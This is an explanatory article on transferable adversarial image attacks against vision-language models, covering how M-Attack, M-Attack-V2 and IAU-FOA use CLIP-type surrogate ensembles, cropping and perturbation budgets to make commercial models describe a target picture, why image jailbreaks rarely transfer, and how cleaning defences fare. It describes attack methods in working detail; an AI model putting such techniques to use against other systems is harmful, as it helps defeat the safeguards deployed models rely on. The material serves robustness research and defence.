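A vision-language model takes a picture and a written request and answers in free text. Like an image classifier, it takes pixels as input, but it has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker's goal may affect transfer separately from the input. Attacks that make such a model describe a different picture from the one it was given transfer well to commercial systems. Image jailbreaks, which use a picture to make a model answer requests it should refuse, barely transfer even between closely related open models.

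### From pixels to text

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projector converts these into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model processes them together with the request. In many open models, the encoder is CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

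Without a true label, the attacker cannot use a classifier's loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) instead used public CLIP-type encoders as surrogates. In the version that later attacks adopted, the attacker chooses a target picture and, without using the language model, changes the original until an encoder gives the two pictures similar vectors. If the original shows a dog and the target shows a bus, a victim model with a similar enough encoder will describe a bus.

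### M-Attack

M-Attack, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, made this approach work on commercial models. With $M$ surrogate encoders $f_m$, it looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\left(f_m(T(x+\delta)),\; f_m(T'(x_{tar}))\right), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

At each step, $T$ and $T'$ randomly crop the two pictures, keeping at least half of each, and enlarge the crops to full size. The surrogates were three versions of CLIP. The attack used a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, as in Wang and colleagues' targeted test on image classifiers.

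To measure success, Li and colleagues had the victim model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 pictures, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best earlier attack in the test reached 42% on GPT-4o, and the 2023 approach reached 2%.

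This is a loose standard for a targeted attack. Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword 82% of the time, but all of them only 13%. The early speech attacks had to produce every word of a sentence, so their success rates are not comparable with these.

Cropping was essential. When Li and colleagues matched whole images instead, the altered image came closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst, which was a clear case of overfitting. Replacing the ensemble with a single encoder cut success by about 40%.

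### Results on 2026 models

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that M-Attack's gradients at successive steps are almost unrelated, even though the crops overlap heavily. The surrogates are vision transformers, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch they process. ResNet-50's gradients stay much more consistent.

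Their attack, M-Attack-V2, therefore averages gradients over ten crops per step. If single-crop gradients vary around their mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and their deviations have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, Zhao and colleagues bound the variance of an average over $K$ crops by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops, this is 10% of the original variance if the deviations are uncorrelated and 28% if their correlation is 0.2. The second term is shared error that averaging cannot remove, because the deviations are what remains after subtracting the mean. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret it as the useful direction that the crops share.

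M-Attack-V2 also uses four CLIP encoders and adds two pictures similar to the target as extra targets. These are the success rates, in percent, with a budget of 16/255 and the 0.3 threshold:

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 53 | 73 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 52 | 75 | 16 |
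| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 61 | 83 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – | 99 | 48 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 88 | 99 | 35 |

All columns except the third use only 100 image pairs, so the rates are imprecise. For example, M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Luna ranges from 58% to 76% across the paper's experiments with the same settings. The larger sample gives lower rates on all five models tested, but M-Attack-V2 still ranks first.

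GPT-6.1 Sol is one of the attacked models and also judges all these results. It rarely counts a failed attack as a success, since the 2023 approach scores at most 5% on any of the six models.

Zhao and colleagues also report that M-Attack-V2 does better after 100 steps than M-Attack after 500. But M-Attack-V2 uses ten crops per step by default, so its 100 steps use 1,000 crops, while M-Attack's 500 steps use 500. The result therefore doesn't show that M-Attack-V2 needs less compute.

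Newer models can be easier or harder to fool than older ones. M-Attack's success fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge also changed between these tests, though probably not by enough to explain such large shifts. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a different attack, which alters both image and text, and found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI's improvement could come from a deliberate defence or a new image encoder.

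Reasoning gives little protection. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3, a reasoning model that can zoom in on parts of a picture. In some cases o3 detected suspicious details, but its final answer still matched the target picture.

IAU-FOA, by Jia and colleagues, matches groups of patches as well as the whole-image vector. It supplements three CLIP surrogates with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stricter threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 pairs, it averaged 75.0% on six commercial models, compared with 34.8% for M-Attack.

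Jia and colleagues chose some of IAU-FOA's settings by comparing success rates on the same six models, which an attacker who sends no queries could not do. Their August 2026 test on five newer models is therefore fairer. IAU-FOA succeeded 55.7% to 61.4% of the time on three GPT-5.6 models, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The ranking of the other attacks is less certain. Jia and colleagues found M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack about equal on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Zhao and colleagues found M-Attack-V2 ahead by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models. Both groups gave the two attacks the same surrogates, but they used different victim models and thresholds, and may have run the attacks differently.

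Other successors change what the attack matches. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with a coarse version of the target image, sharpens it in stages, and also matches features from the surrogates' middle layers. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses three CLIP surrogates and tests its attack on 15 victim models.

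### Which image methods carry over

Input transformations clearly help. On 100 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 67.5% without them, 81.8% with Admix, and 85.5% with its own changes to brightness and colour. Both transformations use five copies of the picture per step, so extra gradients may account for some of the gain. Colour changes seem to help mainly in attacks that already match local detail, since Li and colleagues found that they worked poorly as a replacement for cropping.

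Momentum matters less in M-Attack-V2, which Zhao and colleagues ran with plain signed steps and with MI-FGSM's momentum. Momentum raised the success rate on Claude 3.7 from 46% to 57%, but lowered it from 98% to 96% on GPT-4o and from 90% to 87% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging over ten crops may already remove most of the noise that momentum would smooth out.

The choice of surrogates can decide whether an attack works at all. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of encoders with different patch sizes:

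| Two surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

Claude 3.7 looks almost immune in the last two rows because those surrogates were a poor match for it, as the first row shows. M-Attack's low success on early Claude models may have had the same cause. The DINOv2 results also show that a surrogate need not be a CLIP model or have learned from text.

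Similarity to CLIP still seems to help. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacks AI agents that have to respect price limits. In a preliminary test on different encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 13% and 16% of the time with each of two surrogates alone and 41% with both together, but adding two more raised this only to 45%.

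### Smaller perturbations and cleaned pictures

People can sometimes notice perturbations made with a budget of 16/255. In a user study by Zhao and colleagues, participants flagged 42% of the altered pictures and 2% of the clean ones. Halving the budget to 8/255 lowered the detection rate to 27.4%, but also lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate on the GPT-6 models to between 44% and 51%. At 4/255, the attack succeeded at most 20% of the time on these models.

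A developer can also clean each picture before it reaches the encoder. Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression and DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. These are M-Attack-V2's success rates:

| Cleaning | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, mild | 72% | 20% | 56% |
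| DiffPure, strong | 7% | 6% | 8% |

The strong setting nearly stops the attack, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as close to generating a new picture. They did not test whether the same treatment makes the models worse at describing clean pictures.

Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA against six cleaning methods. The attack still succeeded 58.7% to 80.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% without cleaning. Neither group redesigned its attack to withstand a particular cleaning method, as a determined attacker might.

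### Image jailbreaks

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for a single image that would make a model give harmful and useful answers to many different requests. They studied more than 40 open models, varying the image encoder, the language model, the training data and the amount of safety training.

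The jailbreak images always worked on the surrogate models used to make them, but hardly ever on others. They transferred no better to models that shared an image encoder or a language model with the surrogate. Using an ensemble of eight surrogates did not help either, although a single image could jailbreak all eight. These attacks therefore failed at transfer, whereas many failed attacks on skeleton recognisers did not even fool their surrogates.

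Schaeffer and colleagues found only partial transfer, and only between nearly identical models. In one test, the surrogate and victims started from identical weights, and the victims trained on the surrogate's data plus some more. The attack raised the victims' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate. In another test, the victims were later versions of the surrogate from the same training run. Transfer weakened as training continued, and after three passes through the data the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack.

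Jailbreaks did not always transfer, even between models with identical starting weights. Some developers train the projector first and then train it together with the language model (two-stage training), while others train both together from the start (one-stage training). Jailbreaks made on a one-stage model did not transfer to a two-stage model. Attacking eight near-copies of a victim model at once worked almost as well as attacking the victim directly, except when the victim had two-stage training.

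Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable attacks on vision-language models are impossible. M-Attack later showed that such attacks are possible for a different goal.

### Input space and representation space

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the failed jailbreaks. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both papers. Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representations, the vectors it computes internally. Models trained on similar data should respond similarly to the same input, but may represent it in very different ways. An attack on representations should then transfer only if the two models represent inputs in similar ways.

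Their mathematical example uses two models that compute exactly the same function. The first turns input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, so its output is always the same. Any change to the input therefore affects both equally. A change $\delta$ to the representation shifts the two outputs by

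$$w \cdot \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

Suppose $w = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 0)$, so $\delta$ shifts the first output by 1. If $Q$ rotates vectors by 60 degrees, the second output shifts by 0.5. At 90 degrees the second output does not change, and at 120 degrees it shifts by 0.5 in the opposite direction.

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second model is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the effect on the first, or about 1.2% of it with 4,096 dimensions. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the size of the effect falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, not exponentially as they describe it. Their bound on the chance of a strong effect does fall exponentially.

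The proof shows how representation attacks can fail. It assumes that both models compute the same function, so it does not establish that input attacks succeed between real models.

The experiments fit the distinction better. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on the target models as on the surrogates, while perturbations of the hidden layers mostly did not transfer. Those of the first hidden layer sometimes did, perhaps because the copies had not diverged much by that layer. The pixel budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about four times the usual 16/255.

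They next tested soft prompts, which are continuous vectors, rather than words, added before a language model's input. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model rarely worked on independently developed models, but often transferred between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model. The versions' representations of the same text had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. A second similarity measure, which ignores rotations, reached 0.99 even for some independent pairs. This fits the mathematical example, in which a rotation alone stops transfer.

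Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the input to a vision-language model, while a picture acts more like a change to the language model's internal state. Text-only jailbreaks transferred between some of these models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. The models' representations of pictures were not aligned after the projector. When the group bypassed the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model, the jailbreaks transferred. This suggests that image jailbreaks stop transferring at the projector. Optimising these vectors is not a usable attack on a deployed service, which accepts only pictures and text.

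### How far the explanation goes

M-Attack is the main difficulty for this account. It also changes a picture and relies on the surrogates' representations, yet it transfers to commercial models with unknown encoders and projectors. If every adversarial picture counted as a representation attack, M-Attack should fail unless the victims' representations happened to be aligned with CLIP's.

The attacker's goal may explain the difference. To describe pictures correctly, every model has to preserve what the encoder detects, whatever coordinates it uses to represent it. A perturbation that makes encoders detect a bus can therefore survive different projectors. A jailbreak has to change how the language model behaves. Ordinary picture content doesn't reliably do that, so a jailbreak may depend on unusual vectors that one projector produces and another does not. On this view, an attack transfers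 when it exploits something that both models compute, whether or not it changes the input.

A shared input is not enough for transfer, since optimised text also often fails to transfer between language models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, that their soft-prompt attacks were unstable, and that their measures of similarity may not predict transfer. They also tested only models with a separate projector. Rando and colleagues had found no transfer of image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, which process pictures and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent pictures differently, but did not test this.

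A direct test would change only the attack's goal and keep the surrogates, victims, budget and optimisation method the same. M-Attack optimises against image encoders, while Schaeffer and colleagues optimised through complete vision-language models, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the goal. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention an earlier attack on two complete models that failed to transfer even though it did not aim at a jailbreak, so the harmful goal may not be the only obstacle.
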